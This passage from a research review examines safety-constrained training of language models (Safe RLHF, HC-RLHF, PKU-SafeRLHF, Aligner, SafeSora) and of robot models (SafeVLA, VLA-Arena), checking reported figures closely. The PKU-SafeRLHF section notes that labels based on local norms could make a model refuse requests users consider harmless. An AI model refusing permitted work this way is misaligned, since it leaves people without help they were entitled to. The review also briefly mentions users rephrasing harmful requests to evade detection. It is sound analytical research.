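Keeping the average cost within the limit is a much weaker requirement than making every answer safe. Suppose a chatbot gives two answers equally often, one with a cost of −3 and the other with a cost of +2. The average is −0.5, so the chatbot meets the constraint when d is zero, even though half its answers are harmful.

Dai and colleagues set the margin d to 0 in the first round and 3 in the next two. A margin of 3 requires an average cost of −3 or lower, which rules out this chatbot. But a chatbot whose two answers cost −10 and +2 has an average of −4 and would still pass. The margin guarantees a minimum share of safe answers only if the scores have a floor. If no answer could score below −5, for example, an average of −3 would require at least 60% of answers to be safe. The cost model has no such floor, although a term in its training discouraged extreme scores in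 the later rounds. The measured result of 2.45% is far better than this worst case, but the constraint does not guarantee it.

Later researchers have tried to give Safe RLHF firmer guarantees. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, point out that Safe RLHF does not guarantee that the finished model meets even the limit on average cost. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains the model under a pessimistic version of the constraint, then tests it on prompts held back from training. It uses the average and spread of the costs in this test to calculate an upper bound on the true average cost. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

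In one experiment, all 30 models passed with a limit of zero and 90% confidence. In a single trial at each of five limits, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

The guarantee still covers only the average. If the half-harmful chatbot gave 100 test answers, 50 with a cost of −3 and 50 with a cost of +2, the 90% upper bound on its average cost would be about −0.18, so it would pass the final test. The stricter constraint during training might, however, have steered the model away from such behaviour. The test also doesn't prevent harmful answers during training, and the guarantee assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that people may rephrase harmful requests to evade detection.

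Another weakness of HC-RLHF is that its cost model learns only from comparisons, without the two terms that Dai and colleagues use to fix the position of zero. Adding 10 to every score would leave its loss unchanged, so a proof that the average score is below zero is weak evidence of how many answers people would call harmful.

Dai and colleagues did not prove how quickly their training approaches the best permitted policy. In *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Kline and Wei (2026) prove such rates for two algorithms that use human judgements directly, without fitting a reward model, and can handle conversations of varying length. The proofs assume a finite set of situations and actions, and a policy that can represent any choice of action in each situation. They also assume a known relationship between the quality of a conversation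 and people's judgements. The algorithms need fresh human feedback throughout training, which would be expensive for a large model. The constraint is again on an expected value, although a cap on the probability of a harmful answer would be closer to the original aim.

### PKU-SafeRLHF and degrees of harm

A yes-or-no safety label doesn't distinguish a rude remark from a plan for a terrorist attack. Counting categories of harm doesn't reliably measure severity either, because an answer that falls into several categories may be no worse than one that falls into a single category. In the BeaverTails experiments, a cost based on the average of 14 category classifiers gave much worse results than the learned cost model.

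*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong et al., 2024), with Zhang as third author, added three levels of harm severity. Minor harm can be fixed without outside help, moderate harm calls for government or professional intervention, and severe harm affects whole groups and needs a national or international response. The privacy examples are giving away a friend's contact details (minor), disclosing health records (moderate) and leaking millions of people's data (severe).

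The dataset has 44,600 prompts and 265,000 question-answer pairs, labelled across 19 categories of harm. Language models wrote 77.6% of the prompts, guided by human examples. Three Alpaca models, built on successive generations of Meta's Llama, wrote the answers. Twenty-eight annotators and an AI system labelled the data together. The 166,800 preference annotations include dual preferences, which judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and single preferences, which combine both in one choice.

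Ji and colleagues first trained a classifier to filter harmful exchanges. It distinguished safe from unsafe pairs with 93% accuracy, compared with 88% for Meta's Llama Guard 2, though the new classifier had the advantage of being trained on the dataset's own categories. It was less reliable at judging severity, correctly identifying 85% of moderate cases but only 64% of severe ones and 47% of minor ones.

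They then used the preferences to train the three Alpaca models. The table shows how often each trained model beat its original version, first on helpfulness and then on harmlessness.

| Starting model | BeaverTails, dual | PKU-SafeRLHF, single | PKU-SafeRLHF, dual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 1 | 76.8% / 83.7% | 81.4% / 86.1% | 87.3% / 86.5% |
| Alpaca 2 | 78.7% / 63.8% | 84.3% / 88.6% | 87.4% / 94.0% |
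| Alpaca 3 | 74.9% / 77.1% | 82.5% / 86.8% | 87.8% / 92.5% |

Models trained on dual preferences performed best throughout, but they used Safe RLHF while the models trained on single preferences used ordinary RLHF, so the data may account for only part of the difference. PKU-SafeRLHF's advantage over BeaverTails may also partly reflect the source of the answers, since PKU-SafeRLHF includes answers from all three generations of Alpaca and BeaverTails only from the first.

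### Whose judgements

Annotators are somewhat more consistent when they judge helpfulness and safety separately. In the Safe RLHF project, they agreed on 69.00% of helpfulness judgements and 66.53% of safety judgements, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference.

Dai and colleagues chose 70 annotators from about 200 candidates. All 70 had matched at least 90% of the research team's answers. The team accepted a batch of annotations only if they agreed with at least 90% of a sample from it. These checks catch careless work but also screen out people who sincerely disagree with the researchers about harm. In BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues acknowledged that their annotators had similar cultural backgrounds, which could narrow the preferences in the data, and planned to recruit more widely.

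The definitions of harm also reflect local norms. PKU-SafeRLHF classes expressing a wish to overthrow the government, without acting on it, as moderate harm under national security, and gives organised but unauthorised medium-sized protests the same level under public order. Many people elsewhere would consider some of this legitimate political speech. A model trained on these labels could satisfy its cost limit and still refuse requests that its users consider harmless. Adding annotators from the same background would make the labels more consistent, but it would not make them represent a wider range of views.

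### Correcting answers with Aligner

RLHF requires access to the model's parameters, and has to start again for each new model. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, with Zhang as fifth author, instead trained a small separate model to rewrite other models' answers. It receives the question x and the original answer $y_o$, and learns to produce a corrected answer $y_c$ by minimising

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \mu_\phi(y_c \mid y_o, x)\big],$$

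where $\mu_\phi$ is the probability that the small model gives to the correction. There is no reward model, cost limit or reinforcement learning. GPT-4, Llama 2 and human annotators supplied the corrections in the main training set of 50,000 examples. The small model first practised copying answers unchanged, so that it would learn to leave good ones alone.

Ji and colleagues tested Aligner on 11 models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and several versions of Llama 2. The abstract reports that the 7-billion-parameter version of Aligner improved helpfulness by an average of 68.9%, but this figure comes from tests of empathy and reasoning. The results section reports an average gain of 21.9% on two sets of safety-related questions, which is a better guide to how Aligner handles the conflict between being helpful and avoiding harm. Harmlessness on the same two sets improved by 23.8%.

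Aligner's gains were uneven, and on one set it made the largest Llama 2 model 6.6% less helpful. Asking GPT-4 to criticise and revise its own answers improved helpfulness more than Aligner did (26.6% against 17.5%), but harmlessness less (15.3% against 26.9%).

Ji and colleagues estimate that for a model with 70 billion parameters, RLHF needs 22.5 times the training resources that Aligner does. But using Aligner takes extra computation, because a second model has to process every answer. *Stream Aligner* (2025) changes the method to work sentence by sentence, copying each sentence that is already good and rewriting the others. Developers have long since replaced the models in the original tests, so the percentages describe Aligner's effect on models from 2023 and may not hold for current ones.

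### One reward model in Baichuan 2

Zhang and six Peking University colleagues, including Yaodong Yang, also appear in the alphabetical author list of the technical report on Baichuan 2, a pair of language models from the company Baichuan. *Baichuan 2* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) doesn't list each person's contributions. For the safety training, 10 experts guided 50 outsourced annotators in producing 200,000 attack prompts. Reinforcement learning then used a single reward model that combined helpfulness and harmlessness, without the separate cost limit used in Safe RLHF.

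Yang and colleagues report that harmlessness improved substantially while helpfulness stayed about the same. A single reward model can therefore make a chatbot safer without an obvious loss of usefulness, although they did not compare this approach with Safe RLHF. Their reward model predicted the annotators' choice 81.5% of the time when annotators considered one answer significantly better, but only 54.5% of the time when they were unsure. Some of the disagreement in BeaverTails may likewise come from pairs of answers that are similar in quality.

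On the company's own safety test, the larger Baichuan 2 chat model averaged 97.5%, against 92.3% for a Llama 2 model of the same size. Most of the gap came from "sensitive topics", where Baichuan 2 scored 87.1% and Llama 2 scored 53.4%. Whether an answer on such topics counts as safe depends heavily on whose standards apply.

### SafeSora and the problem of refusal

*SafeSora* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which Zhang did not co-author, extended the two judgements to models that generate video from a written prompt. The dataset has 14,711 prompts, 57,333 videos and 51,691 comparisons, and just under half of the prompts came from real users. Annotators judged each video together with its prompt, because a video that seems harmless alone may be harmful as a response to some requests. Before choosing the more helpful video, they considered how well each one followed the instructions, obeyed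 the laws of nature and conveyed information, and how good it looked. Following instructions mattered most to their choice.

On potentially harmful prompts, 53.39% of the helpfulness preferences contradicted the harmlessness preferences. Unrelated preferences would contradict each other about half the time, so the figure is better evidence that helpfulness and harmlessness are separate qualities than that more of one usually means less of the other. Dai and colleagues, however, treat it as confirmation that the two goals conflict.

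Predicting these preferences was about as hard as it had been for text. The reward model agreed with annotators 65.29% of the time and the cost model 72.41%. GPT-4o, which compared still frames from the videos, agreed with people fairly well on harm labels but poorly on preferences.

A chatbot can refuse a dangerous request and explain why, but a video generator has no obvious way to do the same. When Dai and colleagues trained the prompt-rewriting module and the video generator to favour outputs with good combined scores, helpfulness clearly improved but harmlessness changed little. They also gave 300 provocative prompts to four open video models from 2023 and 2024. The models attempted the harmful requests, and most of the harmless videos were harmless only because the models had failed to follow the instructions. Better video models are therefore likely to produce more harmful videos from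 such prompts.

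## Safety experiments on robot models

Zhang's most recent papers deal with vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Most VLAs learn by copying recorded demonstrations, and some then train further with reinforcement learning to complete more tasks. Neither kind of training usually penalises the robot for breaking things.

On the SafeVLA project page, Zhang and colleagues describe a simulated robot that has to find a bowl and pick it up. The run counts as a success because the robot picks up the bowl, even though it first shoves a cooler across the floor, gets caught beside a bathtub, scatters some billiard balls and repeatedly bangs its arm against a drawer.

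SafeVLA adds the missing penalty for unsafe behaviour. It uses the Lagrangian method to fine-tune SPOC, a vision-language-action (VLA) model that learned household tasks by imitation. The whole procedure, which Zhang and colleagues call the integrated safety approach, has four steps: modelling safety, eliciting risks, constraining the policy and assuring the result.

### From a hazard to a cost

To model safety, Zhang and colleagues write each kind of unsafe behaviour as a yes-or-no test called a predicate. For an accident that happens in a single moment, the test has three conditions: the robot is in a certain kind of situation, it takes a certain type of action, and that action causes harm there. A robot fails the corner test, for example, if it is in a tight space, tries to move and collides with something. Accidents that unfold over several steps need a test on a whole stretch of the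 run. There are five hazards:

- **Corners:** the robot gets stuck in a confined space or keeps colliding there.
- **Blind spots:** it hits something that it saw earlier but can no longer see.
- **Fragile collections:** it damages or displaces delicate objects near the one it is handling.
- **Critical points:** it topples a precarious object, such as a knife on the edge of a table. The software finds these objects by giving everything a slight push and checking what moves.
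- **Dangerous equipment:** it touches something on a list of forbidden objects, such as a gas canister.

Each violation has a cost of 1, and a run's cumulative cost is the total. If an accident unfolds over time, its cost is assigned to the last step. A robot that rams a door 30 times in a corner therefore has a cumulative cost of 30, while one that knocks a knife to the floor has a cost of 1. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real use would require weighting violations by severity, but argue that the right weights depend on the setting.

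To expose risks, they built a benchmark called Safety-CHORES from 150,000 computer-generated homes and a library of 800,000 objects. In the ObjNav task the robot searches several rooms for an object, in PickUp it lifts an object from a surface in front of it, and in Fetch it does both. The robot has two cameras, 20 possible actions and at most 600 steps. The test homes do not appear in training.

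Zhang and colleagues set the cost limit at 20% of the level at which cost settled under FLaRe, an earlier method that fine-tunes the same starting model for task success alone. On ObjNav, the limit is about 2.3 violations per run. The formal problem allows a separate limit for each hazard, but the training procedure adds the costs together and applies one Lagrange multiplier to the total. Training ran for 15 million steps on the simpler tasks and 25 million on Fetch, and average cost usually fell below the limit within the first million.

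### The headline figures

The table shows success rate / cumulative cost. FLaRe-RS is FLaRe with reward shaping, a fixed penalty on cost.

| Training | ObjNav | PickUp | Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC, imitation only | 43.0% / 13.50 | 86.0% / 10.29 | 14.0% / 13.97 |
| FLaRe | 82.2% / 12.36 | 91.2% / 7.08 | 60.5% / 43.36 |
| FLaRe-RS | 75.0% / 4.76 | 91.8% / 7.50 | 45.0% / 18.19 |
| SafeVLA | 86.5% / 1.85 | 92.8% / 0.37 | 63.7% / 8.08 |

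SafeVLA has the highest success rate and the lowest safety cost on all three tasks. On Fetch, training for success alone tripled the original model's safety cost, which shows why a constraint might be useful.

The abstract reports that SafeVLA reduces cost by 83.58% compared with FLaRe. This figure is based on the total cost across three tasks, which is 10.31 for SafeVLA and 62.80 for FLaRe. Fetch accounts for 69% of FLaRe's total, so it affects the figure most. The total does not overstate SafeVLA's improvement, since the reductions on the separate tasks are 85% for ObjNav, 95% for PickUp and 81% for Fetch.

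The choice of baseline matters more, because FLaRe was not trained to avoid accidents and FLaRe-RS was. Compared with FLaRe-RS, the same calculation gives a reduction of about 66%. Zhang and colleagues also tried several fixed penalties. None that met the cost limit matched SafeVLA's success rate, which is better evidence for the adjustable multiplier than the headline reduction is.

SafeVLA's training limited cost to 20% of FLaRe's, so a policy that only just met the limit would have cut cost by 80%. The headline 80% reduction therefore shows that the training met its target, but the target has no independent justification as a safe level. A SafeVLA robot still commits about eight violations in an average Fetch run.

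The reported 3.85% gain in success is relative. Average success rose three percentage points, from about 78% to 81%. With roughly 540 test runs for each method, a gap of that size could be due to chance, but the important result is that success didn't fall.

The final version still gives two figures for SafeVLA's cost on Fetch, 8.084 in the main results and 8.984 in the tests of changed appearance. The headline reduction in cost matches 8.084. The higher figure would make the reduction about 82%.

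### Which accidents disappeared

A breakdown by hazard shows that most of the improvement came from fewer collisions in corners and blind spots:

| Hazard | SPOC | FLaRe | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | 7.451 | 7.790 | 0.535 |
| Blind spots | 5.050 | 3.730 | 1.090 |
| Fragile collections | 0.208 | 0.250 | 0.025 |
| Critical points | 0.350 | 0.220 | 0.055 |
| Dangerous equipment | 0.218 | 0.020 | 0.065 |

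Zhang and colleagues' claim that cost fell substantially in every category is true in comparison with SPOC but not with FLaRe, which touched dangerous equipment less often than SafeVLA did. The numbers are small and the difference may be chance, but nothing in the training would have prevented a real increase, because a policy can offset extra contact with a gas canister by bumping into fewer walls. Separate limits for each category would prevent this trade-off.

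The distribution of costs is more encouraging. Zhang and colleagues report that SafeVLA eliminated runs with a cost above 10, and that its worst run had one thirty-fifth the cost of FLaRe's worst run. This result probably doesn't cover Fetch, where the average cost is above 8.

### Changed homes and impossible tasks

Eliciting risks during training mattered a great deal. When Zhang and colleagues used the same algorithm to train the robot in simple one-room homes without the hazardous arrangements, its safety cost on ObjNav rose from 1.854 to 5.01, slightly worse than FLaRe-RS, and its success rate fell from 86.5% to 64.5%. The test removed the extra rooms and the hazards together, so it doesn't separate their effects.

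They then changed the look of the test homes. The costs were:

| Appearance | ObjNav | PickUp | Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.854 | 0.372 | 8.984 |
| New colours | 3.095 | 1.816 | 15.337 |
| New lighting | 2.490 | 0.687 | 8.516 |
| New materials | 2.983 | 0.638 | 8.244 |
| All three | 3.212 | 0.406 | 12.496 |

Repainting walls, floors and doors made the cost on PickUp almost five times as high and raised the cost on Fetch by 71%, although Zhang and colleagues call these costs stable. On ObjNav, each of the four changes pushed the average cost above the training limit of 2.3. Even the highest of these ObjNav costs was about a quarter of FLaRe's cost in normal conditions, so much of the benefit remained.

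When the instructions used synonyms, SafeVLA's safety cost rose to 2.51, while FLaRe's rose from 12.4 to 41.5. In DivScene, a separate set of 81 scene types that includes hospitals and shops, SafeVLA's average cost was 1.0 and FLaRe's was 10.5, but both models succeeded in fewer than 40% of runs.

Another experiment tested whether the robot had learned to avoid harms outside the original five. GPT-4 examined recordings of unsafe behaviour and proposed new categories, such as hitting walls or getting stuck in doorways. SafeVLA's cost on these was 0.53, compared with 11.14 for FLaRe. However, the original five tests had already caught at least 95% of the violations in each new category, so the result is little evidence of how the robot handles unfamiliar harms.

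In the forced-failure test, Zhang and colleagues gave the robots unfamiliar goals and instructions that the robots almost never carried out. The average cost was 2.20 for SafeVLA, 14.63 for SPOC and 71.68 for FLaRe. FLaRe kept moving and colliding, while SafeVLA often explored cautiously for a while and then stopped, which is usually the right response for a home robot that can't carry out its instructions.

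They take this as evidence that safety has become largely independent of success, but a statistical test supports that less clearly. In SafeVLA's ordinary runs, higher cost still went with failure. The correlation between cost and success was −0.18, compared with −0.39 for FLaRe. SafeVLA's p-value was 0.014, which misses their chosen 1% threshold but would pass the common 5% one, so the link is weaker but probably still exists.

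The final version also describes a physical robot with two arms, which performed the PickUp task and avoided obstacles much as it had in simulation. There are videos of this but no success rate or cost. Unlike the simulated robot, the physical one had help from separate software that converted its camera images into object positions. Zhang and colleagues say that the transfer validates their approach, but they also list the reliance on simulation as a main limitation, which better reflects the evidence.

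### VLA-Arena

SafeVLA reports the effects of training a robot model to avoid particular hazards. VLA-Arena tests models that have not had this training. It has 170 tasks for a simulated robot arm, divided into 11 suites. Five suites concern safety, and the others cover distracting objects, unfamiliar combinations and long sequences of actions.

Every suite has three levels. In one suite, the arm has to move a container without spilling its contents. The container is empty at level 0 (L0), half full at level 1 (L1) and full at level 2 (L2). In another, the number of fragile obstacles rises from zero to one to two. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned six models only on L0 tasks, using 50 human demonstrations per task, and tested them on all three levels.

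The following averages over the five safety suites come from the Zhang and colleagues leaderboard, again as success rate / cumulative cost.

| Model | L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 72% / 5.5 | 46% / 32.6 | 16% / 26.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 75% / 4.3 | 40% / 17.2 | 14% / 14.4 |
| π₀ | 89% / 3.2 | 42% / 10.2 | 18% / 20.0 |
| π₀-FAST | 64% / 3.5 | 26% / 20.3 | 12% / 9.4 |
| UniVLA | 70% / 3.1 | 50% / 20.8 | 17% / 21.6 |
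| SmolVLA | 33% / 3.1 | 14% / 15.5 | 3% / 6.3 |

Success falls sharply and cost rises as the tasks differ more from the training data. SmolVLA has the lowest cost at L2 mainly because it almost never succeeds, so cost and success are best read together.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models pursue the task at the expense of safety whenever the two conflict, but the data don't establish that. A model trained only with empty containers has never had a reason to carry one gently, so it may not recognise the danger. At L2 in the suite about avoiding hazards such as a lit candle, π₀ succeeded less often than OpenVLA (0% against 20%) but was hardly any safer, with a cost of 15.6 against 15.7.

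With half-full containers, each model's average cost is exactly ten times its success rate (6.6 at 66%, 7.6 at 76%, 1.8 at 18%). This would happen if every successful delivery had a cost of 10 and every failure had a cost of zero. Either every successful delivery spilled something, which would be a finding about the models, or the scoring rule simply assigns a cost to delivery itself.

The benchmark can also vary an instruction or an image while the task stays the same. In instructions, it replaces up to four words with closely related ones, such as "vessel" for "bowl". In images, it adds new lighting, then new colours, a shifted camera and finally visual noise. Models mostly tolerated the new wording, but struggled with the shifted camera and even more with noise. When Zhang and colleagues swapped the destinations of familiar objects, success fell to almost nothing, so they suspect that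 the models were making little use of the instructions, which would explain their tolerance for new wording.

More varied training helped only on similar tasks. Adding L1 demonstrations to π₀'s training raised its success rate with one obstacle from 36% to 90%, but with two obstacles the rate rose only from 38% to 40%. With entirely new kinds of object, it fell from 16% to 2%. These figures measure success, so they don't directly test SafeVLA's approach of training on many hazards, but they suggest that a robot may learn the hazards it trains on without learning to recognise new ones.

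According to a Papernotes summary of the ICML version, tests on physical Franka arms showed the same decline. The success rate fell from 60% at L0 to 3.3% at L2, and safety violations rose from none in ten runs to four in ten.

Newer models do better than the original six, none of which averaged above 14% at L2 across all 11 suites. *StellaVLA* (2026) reports 84% at L0, 62% at L1 and 43% at L2, but the comparison favors StellaVLA because it receives a demonstration of the target task at test time. Long tasks remain very hard. In *GTI* (2026), whose averages match the task counts of the long-horizon suite, the model π₀.₅ succeeded on 85.8% of L0 tasks and none at L2. GTI's method raised the L2 figure to 6.0%.

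These results concern success, and researchers can use a benchmark without using its safety score. *LoopVLA* (2026) trains and tests only at L0, where the obstacle suite has no obstacles, and reports the average success rate. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) is a separate benchmark on the gap between success and safety, which the bowl-fetching robot illustrates.

### Other ways to keep a robot safe

Critics of SafeVLA mostly object to the Lagrangian method. According to *VLSA* (2025), reinforcement learning treats safety as a soft objective and provides no mechanism to enforce a boundary once the robot is running. This is partly unfair because SafeVLA's training does have an explicit limit, although it applies only to the average across runs.

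VLSA's alternative, AEGIS, is a safety layer that enforces explicit physical constraints while the robot operates. An owner could add it to an existing model without retraining. The *VLSA* abstract reports a 59.16% improvement in obstacle avoidance rate and a 17.25% increase in task success. The increase in task success is plausible because a robot that hits an obstacle often fails its task too.

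A layer of this kind depends on an accurate description of the danger. Keeping an arm away from a vase can be described geometrically, but carrying soup without spilling it is harder to describe that way. English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026) raise a different problem in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*. They argue that existing safety measures prevent only collisions caused by the robot's next action, while a robot moving quickly towards a wall may need to brake several steps earlier. They propose guiding the model while it generates its actions.

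*ShieldVLA* (2026) still trains the policy for safety but drops the single trade-off between reward and cost. It learns to estimate, from camera images, the region in which the robot can still stay safe. The policy trains for reward inside that region and for recovery near its edge. Under the Lagrangian method, a large enough reward can outweigh a violation in any state. Across five benchmarks, ShieldVLA's cost was 57% lower on average than SafeVLA's, and its success rate was 13 percentage points higher.

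That is the most direct challenge to SafeVLA's results. But ShieldVLA learns its estimate of the safe region, so the mathematics behind it doesn't guarantee that the estimate is right. Its training signal comes from a vision-language model that scores scenes for safety against a written rubric, which removes the need for hand-labelled costs but adds a source of error. In Tetteh and Fleming's driving experiments, a simpler image-scoring model gave no warning of collisions, which is a reason to check ShieldVLA's scores carefully.

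*SafeDojo* (2026) addresses the accidents that happen during training. It uses a video world model to predict the results of a robot's actions, including future safety costs, and optimises the VLA under constraints on those predictions. This applies SafeDreamer's basic idea to robots that follow written instructions. *SafeDojo* criticises SafeVLA for not using such predictions to anticipate danger, and run-time layers for leaving the underlying policy unimproved.

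The argument for predicting accidents is strongest outside a simulator. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, points out that practice runs on physical robots are expensive and that unsafe exploration has physical consequences. SafeVLA avoids both problems by training entirely in simulation, but it then depends on how well the simulator matches a real home. A video world model has a similar weakness, since a policy can learn to exploit the model's failure to predict a spill or a collision.

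A developer could combine these methods by training a policy with SafeVLA or ShieldVLA and putting a run-time layer between it and the motors. Zhang and colleagues want to combine trained safeguards with physical safety measures. They also plan to try training objectives that focus on the worst runs instead of the average, and uncertainty estimates that would make the robot more cautious when it is unsure.
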